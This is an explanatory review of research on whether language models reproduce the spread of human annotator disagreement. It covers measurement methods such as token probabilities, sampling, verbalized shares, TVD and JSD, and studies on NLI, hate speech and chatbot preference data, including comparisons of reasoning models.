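# Do language models represent human disagreement? Annotators, opinion surveys and the effect of instruction tuning

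## Annotator disagreement and how a model's version of it is measured

Annotators are people who read texts and assign each one a category, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", so that a computer program can learn the category from their examples. They often disagree. For example, three of five annotators marked the English tweet "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist" as offensive, and two did not. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), the report on a competition for programs that learn from such splits, gives this tweet two labels. The hard label is the majority's answer, "offensive". The soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer, 60% offensive and 40% not offensive.

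The tweet comes from a collection of about 10,000 tweets selected for divisive content about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and the Black Lives Matter movement. All annotators agreed on only 42% of them. In the competition's three other collections, full agreement ranged from 65% to 86%.

Language models now do much of this labelling. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) list text classification, comparing chatbot answers and grading other models among the tasks that models have taken over from people. A model that always labels the tweet above "offensive" agrees with the majority but leaves out the judgement of two of the five annotators. How much that matters depends on why those two disagreed.

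### Why people disagree

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, used the same collection of tweets to check whether annotators disagreed through carelessness, which would make their disagreement worth little. A trained linguist read 1,518 tweets on which annotators had split 3–2 and gave each one a most probable cause. Only 2 looked like slips. Another 218 lacked information that a reader would need. For example, "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" opens a thread, and nobody can judge its tone without the rest. A further 302 were ambiguous, mainly through figurative language, as in "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence." The linguist attributed the remaining 996, about two thirds, to the annotators' own beliefs and sensitivities. Some readers take "U r going to jail" as a threat, for instance, and others are not bothered by it.

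That two-thirds figure is uncertain because the linguist never questioned the annotators and had to infer personal bias from a tweet's divisive subject. A second linguist, who labelled a sample of 200 tweets, reached only moderate agreement with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and about 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause. There were also very few slips, partly because the makers of the collection had screened out poor workers.

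*Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examines disagreements in a more technical task, labeling named entities, where annotators decide whether a name in a text refers to a person, a place, an organization or something else. Plain annotator error explained 10.5% of the disagreements in one dataset, 41.5% in another and 67.2% in a third. The guidelines also caused much of the disagreement, because their definitions had changed between versions, so a label could be an error under one version and acceptable under another. A supermarket that somebody is driving to, for example, could be labeled a place or an organization. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the simpler example of "Berlin decided ...", where Berlin could be a location or an organization, and each annotator has to choose between them unless the instructions say which to use.

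Annotators can disagree systematically because of their backgrounds. For one of the competition's datasets, on immigration and Brexit, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people judged the same 1,120 tweets for hate speech. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group saw none. Six people are a very small sample, but random errors would not all go in the same direction.

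Differences in taste alone can also make annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged pairs of chatbot answers. By their criteria, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples they examined by hand, the most frequent cause was length. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of the cases.

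Every annotation task has some noise. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite an experiment in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four tasks. Small panels add sampling error. If 60% of a population would call a tweet offensive, a majority of five people drawn at random will still choose "not offensive" about 32% of the time. The human distribution, meaning the share of people who chose each answer, is therefore an estimate, and it is a rough one with only five annotators.

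### How the majority label became standard

Most machine learning assumes that each item has one correct output. Models are trained to produce that output and scored on how often they do. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grants that the assumption makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", on which nearly everyone agrees. Annotation projects also applied it to questions about toxicity or word meaning, treating low agreement as a sign of low quality and using the majority vote as the correct label.

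Dawid and Skene proposed a more refined method in 1979. They assumed that each item has one true label, which nobody observes directly, and that each annotator has a personal pattern of errors. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels, with more weight given to annotators it currently rates as reliable, and re-rating the annotators by how well they match those estimates. Xu and Jurgens point out that this assumption attributes all disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. The algorithm will give less weight to an annotator who keeps marking hate where the others see none, whether she is careless or the only one who recognizes the slur.

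A majority label records a 3–2 split and a 5–0 verdict alike as "offensive", and doesn't show who dissented. Some dataset makers drop contested items altogether. The original release of HelpSteer2, one of the two chatbot datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, left out the examples with high disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) lists richer records that researchers have tried instead: the full distribution of labels, the annotators' confidence, and secondary labels. Plank would replace the word "disagreement" with "human label variation", since "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold.

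Not everyone wants to preserve the variation between annotators. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and an interview study, counts annotators' values and beliefs among the sources of "annotation issues" and recommends better instructions and a refined labelling scheme. These changes make sense when an external standard, such as a website's written rules, determines the right label, but they help much less when the goal is to learn what people think.

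### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and for every possible next token it outputs a probability. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula. The network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

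$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, an adjustable setting. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. A base model has trained on a great deal of disagreement, because people write conflicting things. But it continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

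Post-training is the umbrella term for everything that turns this into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, so that it answers instead of merely continuing. (Several studies use "instruction-tuned" loosely, for any model that has gone through post-training of whatever kind.)

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers usually take the majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model, so this method also discards dissent. Annotators do not always apply their own standards either. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions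 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers or paying clients often decide which values take priority.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using automatic checks instead of human preferences. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and a program tests each answer and rewards the correct ones. Many "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, get their skill from this kind of training. Ni and colleagues worried that RLVR optimizes for tasks with a single determinate answer, while many labelling tasks have several defensible ones.

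### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

A model normally gives one answer when asked whether a tweet is offensive. To compare the model with annotators who split 60/40, researchers need a distribution over its possible answers, and there are three common ways to get one.

One way to measure a model's version of annotator disagreement is to read its token probabilities. The researcher gives the model the question and its options, then looks up the probability of each option as the next token. This takes a single query, provided the developer exposes the probabilities. Some of the probability usually falls on tokens that are not options, such as "Well" or "As", so researchers commonly drop those and rescale the rest. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities describe the answer that follows one particular chain of reasoning, and another run may produce a different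 chain.

A sampled distribution comes from asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers. Ni and colleagues asked about each item ten times, at a temperature of 0.7 for conventional models and 0.6 for reasoning models.

To get a verbalized distribution, the researcher asks the model to write out the share of people who would give each answer, as in "60% would say yes". *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes a probability for each class as text, and a program converts the text into numbers.

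Different ways of measuring a model's distribution over answers can give very different results for the same model. Suppose the token probabilities for three options are 98%, 1% and 1%. Ten samples at temperature 1 have about an 82% chance of all naming the leading option, which gives a sampled distribution of 100/0/0. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the probabilities to roughly 83/8/8. No temperature will turn them into 60/30/10, because two options with equal probability stay equal at every temperature.

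*D-Models and E-Models* (2026) describes the token probabilities of most models as excessively polarized, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares how people and a model interpret words like "only". Sampling the model repeatedly at temperature 1.0 produced nearly the same rating every time, and exactly the same rating under some conditions. According to the paper, repeated runs of one model add noise around one fixed judgment, while people differ because they interpret the sentence differently. Repeated samples from one model therefore can't replace responses from different people.

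The same model may still write "60% would call this offensive" when the prompt asks for shares. The two results can be consistent, because the prompts often ask different questions. Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label when sampling, but asked what proportion of annotators would choose a label when they wanted a verbalized distribution. A model with a perfect estimate of a 60/40 split should answer "offensive" to the first question every time. A sampled 100/0 split is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, though it is good evidence of what a user would receive. Early studies disagreed about which measurement comes closest to human answers.

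### Measuring the gap

Take a question with the answers "agree", "neither" and "disagree". People divide 60/30/10 and a model gives 98/1/1.

Entropy measures how widely a single distribution spreads over its options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and largest when the options are equally popular. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) uses the entropy of the human labels to measure how far people disagree. In the example, entropy is about 1.30 bits for the people and 0.16 for the model. Normalized entropy divides by the maximum, here $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, so that questions with different numbers of options can be compared. The two values are then 0.82 and 0.10.

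Entropy ignores which option got which share. Total variation distance (TVD) compares two distributions option by option:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The differences in the example are 0.38, 0.29 and 0.09. They add up to 0.76, and half of that is the TVD, 0.38. This means 38 of every 100 model answers would have to change to reproduce the human split. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) chose TVD in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* partly because it is symmetric, always lies between 0 and 1, and can be read directly in units of probability. Some studies use related measures, such as the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Nie and colleagues preferred and which also ranges from 0 to 1.

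TVD ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey answers "strongly agree", a model that always answers "agree" and a model that always answers "strongly disagree" both have a TVD of 1. On ordered scales, Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying each share that moves by the number of steps it moves, and using the rearrangement with the smallest total. Turning 98/1/1 into 60/30/10 moves a share of 0.29 by one step and a share of 0.09 by two, so the distance is 0.29 + 0.18 = 0.47. Some studies divide by the length of the scale, here two steps, so that the maximum is 1.

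Two more invented models show why one measure is seldom enough.

| Agree / neither / disagree | Same majority label as people? | Entropy in bits (normalized) | TVD from people | Wasserstein distance, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: 60/30/10 | – | 1.30 (0.82) | 0 | 0 |
| Model A: 98/1/1 | yes | 0.16 (0.10) | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Model B: 60/10/30 | yes | 1.30 (0.82) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model C: 10/30/60 | no | 1.30 (0.82) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

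Models A and B have the same accuracy because they pick the same majority label, although A loses almost all of the spread in the human labels and B keeps all of it. Model C matches the entropy of the human labels exactly, but with the opinions reversed.

A related measure is the correlation between the model's variance and the human variance across a dataset. For a yes/no label that a share $p$ of annotators chose, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at an even split. Ni and colleagues use the correlation to see whether the model's answers spread out on the same items as people's do. This is useful for flagging contested items, but like entropy, it can't distinguish a share of 0.2 from a share of 0.8, because their variances are equal. The correlation can also be perfect when the model understates the disagreement on every item, as when the human shares on two items are 0.4 and 0.5 and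 the model's are 0.1 and 0.2. Ni and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the human and model shares, which for a yes/no label equals TVD.

### Confidence is not predicted disagreement

A model's confidence is its estimate of the chance that its own answer is correct. This differs from its estimate of the share of people who would choose each label, but the two are easy to confuse because both are percentages attached to labels.

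The usual test of confidence is calibration. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

Calibration error is misleading when "right" means "matches the majority label". Suppose annotators split 60/40 on each of 100 tweets. A model that always puts 100% on the majority label has 100% accuracy, 100% confidence and zero calibration error, yet it gives no probability to the label that 40% of the annotators chose. A model that always outputs 60/40 matches the annotators exactly, but its accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%, so its calibration error is 0.40.

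Baan and colleagues showed the same effect on real data, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. A predictor that copied the human shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that they had trained for the task. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that picks a better temperature after training. RoBERTa's calibration error dropped to 0.03, but its average TVD from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Readers can therefore learn very little about disagreement from a claim that a model is "well calibrated" unless they also know what the model's probabilities were compared with.

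### Three aims

Success also depends on what a model is supposed to do with disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims and applies them to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion, requires a response to cover the range of views people hold, from broad expansion to no change. Steerable pluralism requires the model to faithfully follow a perspective when someone specifies one, such as priority for people with limited mobility. Distributional pluralism requires the model's answers to occur in the same proportions as in a stated population, such as 50% for broad expansion, 30% for expansion with exemptions and 20% for no change.

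The distances above are relevant to distributional pluralism, but whether a model should pursue that aim is a separate dispute. Even if it should, the choice of population matters. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A, and a model that swaps the two percentages. People and model both split 50/50 overall, so the TVD is zero, even though it is 0.6 within each group.

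## Sentence pairs labelled by 100 people: the first tests

Five annotators give only a rough estimate of how a population would divide, so a fair test of a language model needs larger panels. Researchers recruited some of the first large panels for natural language inference (NLI). Each item is a pair of sentences. The annotator assumes the first is true and decides whether it implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water" implies that the woman is outside, rules out that she is in her living room, and leaves open whether she has brown hair.

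Those examples come from the annotator instructions in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019). The field's usual working definition is that one sentence entails another if a typical reader would infer from the first that the second is most likely true. Human readers are therefore the only standard, and no outside fact can settle who is right when they infer different things. The three fixed options also make it easy to compare a model's distribution with the human one.

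Most of the pairs in this section come from two collections, SNLI and MNLI. For SNLI, as *SHALA-LLM* describes, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For MNLI, crowd workers followed the same procedure with a wider range of written and spoken English.

### Disagreement in larger panels

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five NLI collections and asked 50 people to rate every pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with 39 ratings each on average. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings would scatter around a single answer. To test this, they held back ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine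 several. They then compared how well the models predicted the held-back ratings. Most pairs needed only one curve. In 20% of them, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted better. In one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because a lone sentence leaves out too much and each reader fills the gaps differently. Using a separate set of pairs, they showed raters single words, full sentences or a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts also take more effort to judge, which may explain some of the increase, but the experiment gives no evidence that more context reduces disagreement.

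A year later, Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. It contains 1,514 pairs from SNLI, 1,599 from MNLI and 1,532 items from αNLI, a related task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end. To keep out careless workers, they gave applicants a test of five easy items, which about 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI pairs failed. They then mixed items with known answers into the real work and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI in the calibration experiment described earlier.

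The majority label from the 100 annotators differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI pairs, 32% of the MNLI pairs and 11% of the αNLI items. Lee, An and Thorne (2023) put the overall rate at 22% in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* In one pair, a woman wearing headphones is sitting on a bench, and the second sentence is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral.

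These rates would be much lower for NLI data in general. Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so the sample leans towards high disagreement, as *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) also notes. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one, each of which has about 10,000 pairs.

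### Why an even split is hard to beat

Most experiments on ChaosNLI use the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD). It compares each of two distributions, $p$ and $q$, with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}},\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

Identical distributions have a JSD of 0, and with natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.83. When Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI to a fresh panel of 100 people, the average JSD between the two panels was between 0.04 and 0.07. A model that matched the first panel as closely as the second panel did would score in that range.

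A single answer can be far from the distribution of human labels. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the second is "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." Whether the first implies or contradicts the second depends on whether "sorry" counts as an apology, and the annotators split almost evenly. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) report in *Lost in Inference* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, chose contradiction.

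| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | TVD from people | JSD from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 48% | 12% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama's answer, given every time | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Majority label, given every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The second row shows what a user would receive if Llama always gave its top answer. Llama's token probabilities may well have been less lopsided. Contradiction was also the original MNLI label, so the usual scoring would count Llama's answer as correct.

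The even split is much closer to the human distribution than either fixed answer, although it contains no information about the sentences. A model can therefore score fairly well on a collection chosen for disagreement by being unsure about everything, so any result needs to be compared with this baseline.

The models tested in 2020 did poorly on that comparison. Nie and colleagues tested nine, including BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on more than 900,000 SNLI and MNLI pairs with one label each. On the SNLI pairs, the best model had a JSD of 0.22, compared with 0.38 for an even split. On the MNLI pairs, the best model had a JSD of 0.31, slightly worse than the even split's 0.30. Larger versions of the same model were more accurate, but on the MNLI pairs they were further from the human distribution. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had already found that BERT's probabilities matched human ratings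 poorly, even on the pairs where BERT chose the majority answer.

### Lee, An and Thorne's test of instruction-tuned models

Those earlier models were trained on a single label per pair, so there was little reason to expect a human-like spread from them. Lee and colleagues tested whether instruction-tuned models, which had much broader training, would do better. They grouped the models by how much NLI data their training included. Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML were trained on some NLI examples during instruction tuning, and Stable Vicuna was trained on none. The amount was unknown for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

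Lee and colleagues used both sampled distributions and token probabilities. The paper gives the number of samples per item as 100 in one place and 500 in another. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so any option outside those five was given a probability of zero. They randomised the order of the options because models tend to favour certain positions. They measured distance with JSD and "distribution calibration error", which is another name for TVD.

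| Model | Parameters | TVD, αNLI items | TVD, SNLI pairs | TVD, MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-L | 0.78 billion | 0.255 | 0.382 | 0.325 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | 0.171 | 0.264 | 0.304 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 0.154 | 0.289 | 0.293 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 175 billion | 0.249 | 0.374 | 0.402 |
| Stable Vicuna | 13 billion | 0.368 | 0.451 | 0.342 |

Within the Flan-T5 family, the two larger models matched the distribution of human labels more closely than the smallest did. Across families, size was a poor predictor of this match, since GPT-3 was further from the human labels than the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on all three parts. GPT-3's JSD on the MNLI pairs was 0.373, worse than assigning equal probability to every label.

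GPT-3's main problem was overconfidence. The entropy of its answers was below 0.1 on most items, while the human entropy on SNLI and MNLI pairs was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. Stable Vicuna, by contrast, was underconfident on nearly every item. This gave it the best TVD of any model on the 100 items with the most human disagreement, 0.240 against 0.494 for GPT-3. Lee and colleagues dismissed the result as a coincidence because Stable Vicuna was the least accurate model overall. The result would also be expected from the even-split baseline.

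The experiment's prompts asked the model to choose the correct relationship between the sentences, not to estimate how 100 people would divide, so a one-sided answer is weak evidence that the model lacked that information. Ni and colleagues later got closer matches on other tasks by asking directly what share of people would choose each answer.

The estimates also depended on the estimation method and the wording of the prompt. Stable Vicuna's average TVD on a trial sample was 0.379 from token probabilities and 0.568 from repeated sampling. Lee and colleagues used this sample to pick the better method for each model, so the main comparison is between sampled distributions from Flan-T5 and token probabilities from GPT-3. When they varied the prompt, GPT-3's TVD on the SNLI pairs went from 0.374 to 0.453. But the choice of method made almost no difference for GPT-3 when the options were numbered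 (0.345 and 0.349), so its overconfidence was probably real, at least with the prompt used.

The study also cannot show what instruction tuning does to a model, because it includes no base models. Models with NLI examples in their instruction tuning generally did better than those without, but they also differed in size, design and training data. The closest to a controlled comparison is between the two GPT-3 versions. On the trial sample of 300 items, text-davinci-003 was slightly more accurate than text-davinci-002 (66.7% against 64.0%) but slightly further from the human label distribution (0.345 against 0.317). These differences are only weak evidence because they are small and the sample is limited.

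### Giving the model a few human explanations

Collecting a hundred labels per item is expensive, so in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to get a similar distribution from four annotators who also explained their answers. They used 341 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI for which an earlier project had collected four explanations from expert linguists, and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B.

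Each prompt contained the sentence pair, three lettered options and, in some conditions, an explanation presented as a comment. In another condition, the comment ended with "so I choose" followed by the linguist's label. The researchers read the model's scores for the three letters and averaged them over all six orders of the options. The results below are also averaged over prompts with one explanation each.

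| Source of the distribution | TVD from the 100 people |
|---|---|
| Even split | 0.350 |
| The linguists' labels alone | 0.296 |
| Mixtral alone | 0.342 |
| Mixtral with explanations | 0.290 |
| Mixtral with explanations and labels | 0.232 |
| Llama 3 alone | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 with explanations | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 with explanations and labels | 0.254 |

Without help, Mixtral was barely better than an even split, and the explanations improved it considerably. With the labels added, it did better than both its unaided estimate and the four linguists' labels. Llama 3 started closer to people's answers and improved very little, though it reached 0.245 when all four explanations and labels were in one prompt.

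Some of the closeness comes from the researchers' choice to convert the scores into probabilities at a temperature of 20, which makes the probabilities much more even. With two options, a 5-point lead in raw score gives a 99/1 split at temperature 1 but about 56/44 at temperature 20. Neither model would produce such even splits in ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues also found that distributions closer to the human ones aren't always more useful for training. They trained RoBERTa on each model's distributions and tested how well it picked the majority label on other ChaosNLI pairs. Mixtral's distributions were closer to the human ones than Llama 3's (distances of 0.232 and 0.254), but RoBERTa scored lower after training on Mixtral's (0.576 against 0.621, where 1 is perfect). It scored 0.650 after training on the 100-person labels.

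To explain this, they used distance correlation, which measures whether items that are far apart in the human data are also far apart in the model's output. A model that predicts an even split on every item scores 0, however small its TVD. Llama 3 scored 0.802 and Mixtral 0.709. Llama 3's distributions were too flat, but the way they varied from item to item was closer to the human data than Mixtral's.

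The linguists' explanations still cost money, so a follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), had language models write them instead. These worked about as well as human ones when a few human labels guided the selection. In both studies, the best estimates relied on people's labels for the same items the model was estimating. The method may be a good way to stretch a small annotation budget, but it is weak evidence that a model can predict disagreement unaided. In early trials, Chen and colleagues had difficulty getting estimates by directly asking a model what share of people chose each label. They also cite work by Pavlovic and Poesio in which GPT-3.5's estimates for the SemEval competition's datasets matched the human shares poorly.

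### Retests with newer models

Madaan and colleagues later tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on ChaosNLI, using the models' token probabilities to compare them with the distribution of human labels. Unlike Nie and colleagues, they found that larger models were closer to the human distribution. The distance also fell steadily during training in two models they trained from scratch. All six base models were closer than an even split across the labels, but they were still much further from the human distribution than one human panel is from another.

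They also read 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had got "wrong" and found that every one left some room for interpretation. Replacing the original five-person labels with the 100-person majority raised the model's accuracy on ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs from 64% to 70%, so some of its apparent errors were errors in the original labels.

Some of the researchers behind the explanation experiments later tested reasoning models. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven openly available models before and after they wrote out their reasoning. Afterwards, the models' answers were closer to the human distribution in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and ChaosNLI part. Accuracy did not always improve as well. On the MNLI pairs, a Qwen model moved closer to the human distribution while its accuracy dropped from 69% to 64%.

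The team then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the MNLI pairs, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in how far the models' probabilities were from people's labels, while 83% depended on which model read the text. The reasoning largely determined the top answer, but how the remaining probability was spread over the other options depended mostly on the model.

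The distances after reasoning, between 0.07 and 0.13, are on a different scale from the human-to-human range, although the numbers look close. The team divided each raw score by the sum of the scores, which flattens the resulting distribution. Scores of 20, 18 and 17 become 36%, 33% and 31%, whereas the standard formula at temperature 1 gives 84%, 11% and 4%. The paper also calls its measure both the Jensen–Shannon distance and the divergence, which is the distance squared. If the figures are divergences, an even split would score at least 0.09 on the MNLI pairs, and the models' 0.07 to 0.08 is only a modest improvement on that. A check with the standard formula supported the finding about what reasoning changes.

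Madaan and colleagues tested only base models, and the 2026 study tested only post-trained models. Because the two teams also converted scores into probabilities differently, comparing their numbers can't show whether post-training moved models closer to people or further away.

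## Hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences: tests of reasoning models

Annotators rely more on their own values and tastes when they judge hate speech, emotions or chatbot answers than when they compare two sentences. Ni and colleagues tested language models on all three tasks. They asked the models what share of the annotators chose each label, which is a more direct question than most earlier studies had asked.

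They were mainly interested in reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning can compare several opinions before it answers, which might improve its estimate. But RLVR might train it to settle on one label too firmly.

### Five datasets and sixty setups

One dataset consists of posts from the social network Gab that annotators labeled as hate speech or not. Three more come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and ask whether a comment expresses a positive emotion, a negative one or an ambiguous one, respectively. The fifth is HelpSteer2, in which annotators chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Every question has two possible labels, so a single number, such as the share of annotators who said "hate speech", describes the whole human distribution.

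Ni and colleagues kept only items with at least four annotators, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. They drew 1,000 random items from each dataset. They also selected 200 divided items per dataset, on which at least two annotators opposed the majority and the minority share was between a third and a half.

The team tested models in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each size, they paired a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family (labeled "RLVR") with an ordinary assistant that had the same base model (labeled "RLHF"). The assistants answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning when prompted to (chain-of-thought prompting, called step-by-step prompting below). Together with the reasoning models, that makes three reasoning settings. The team ran each setting at all five sizes, with and without five example items,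 and with a verbalized and a sampled distribution, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 setups.

Every prompt contained the guidelines from the original annotation project. The guidelines for the Gab posts defined hate speech as a post that attacked people's dignity, called for violence or used vulgar or offensive language. The prompt also told the model to consider how cultural and social context might affect people's reading of the post. The model then either estimated the share of annotators who would choose "hate speech", such as 0.3, or named the most likely label ten times.

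The two measures of disagreement are again the correlation between the model's variances and the human variances, and the average gap between predicted and actual shares. An example from the paper shows how they can conflict. Suppose 33% of annotators call one post hateful and 40% call another hateful. Model A predicts 40% and 33%, and Model B predicts 15% and 40%. A has the smaller average gap (0.07 against 0.09). But B correctly predicts more disagreement about the second post, so its correlation is 1, while A reverses the order and has a correlation of −1. B is the better choice for someone who wants to send contested posts to a human reviewer.

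### Stated shares against sampled answers

The main results are win rates, meaning how often one setting did better than another when everything else stayed the same.

| Comparison | Smaller gap, random items | Smaller gap, divided items | Better at the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized beats sampled distribution | 92.5% | 98.3% | 28.3% |
| Reasoning model beats assistant | 62.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
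| Assistant with step-by-step prompting beats direct answer | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Five examples beat none | 41.3% | 37.3% | 30.7% |

Verbalized distributions also had the better correlation in 95% of the 120 comparisons, and did worse only at picking the majority label. Ni and colleagues conclude that predicting the majority and predicting disagreement are separate abilities, and that researchers need to test both.

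The experiment's design almost guarantees the 98.3% figure, because the sampling prompt asked only for the majority label. A model that correctly names that label all ten times is off by 0.33 to 0.5 on a divided item, and most of the sampled results were in that range.

The 95% figure is more informative because sampled answers could have varied more on contested posts than on clear ones, even with a prompt that asked for the majority label. But they seldom did so as reliably as the stated shares did. Some annotation projects query a model several times and keep its most frequent answer, so they may overlook disagreement.

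All the results below use verbalized distributions unless the text says otherwise.

### Reasoning models against ordinary assistants

The paper's main result, the 18% in the table, is that the reasoning models came closer to the human shares than the assistants did in only 9 of 50 comparisons on divided items. On random items, they came closer 62% of the time. The paper's own table marks this result as statistically significant, although the text describes the random-sample results as mixed.

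The 18% win rate makes the reasoning models look worse than it should. A recount from the paper's model-by-model scores gives that figure, 9 wins out of 50, only if each reasoning model is compared with the better of the assistant's two results, direct or step-by-step. The reasoning models won 11 of the 50 comparisons against step-by-step prompting alone and about half against direct answers. The same recount for correlation, where the paper reports a 40% win rate, gives them 26 wins out of 50 against step-by-step prompting alone. So the reasoning models were about as good as the assistants at ranking posts by how contested they are, but they understated the split on the most contested ones.

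Ni and colleagues' reading of 40 Gab posts fits this pattern. They picked posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and the company's ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, made very different predictions. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 on 87.5% of them, a figure that doesn't describe Gab posts in general because of how the posts were picked. R1 tended to predict as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way. For example, it did not treat "the left" as a protected group, so it predicted little disagreement about a post attacking "the left". V3's explanation was that people who identify with the left might find the post offensive. Predicting less disagreement helps on a random sample, where annotators mostly agree, and hurts on items chosen for disagreement.

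Step-by-step prompting helped the assistants in 70% of comparisons overall, but much more consistently when the prompt contained no examples. By the same kind of recount, it reduced the gap on divided items in 24 of 25 comparisons without examples and in 11 of 25 with five. Adding examples reduced the gap in 80% of comparisons on random Gab posts but in none on chatbot preferences.

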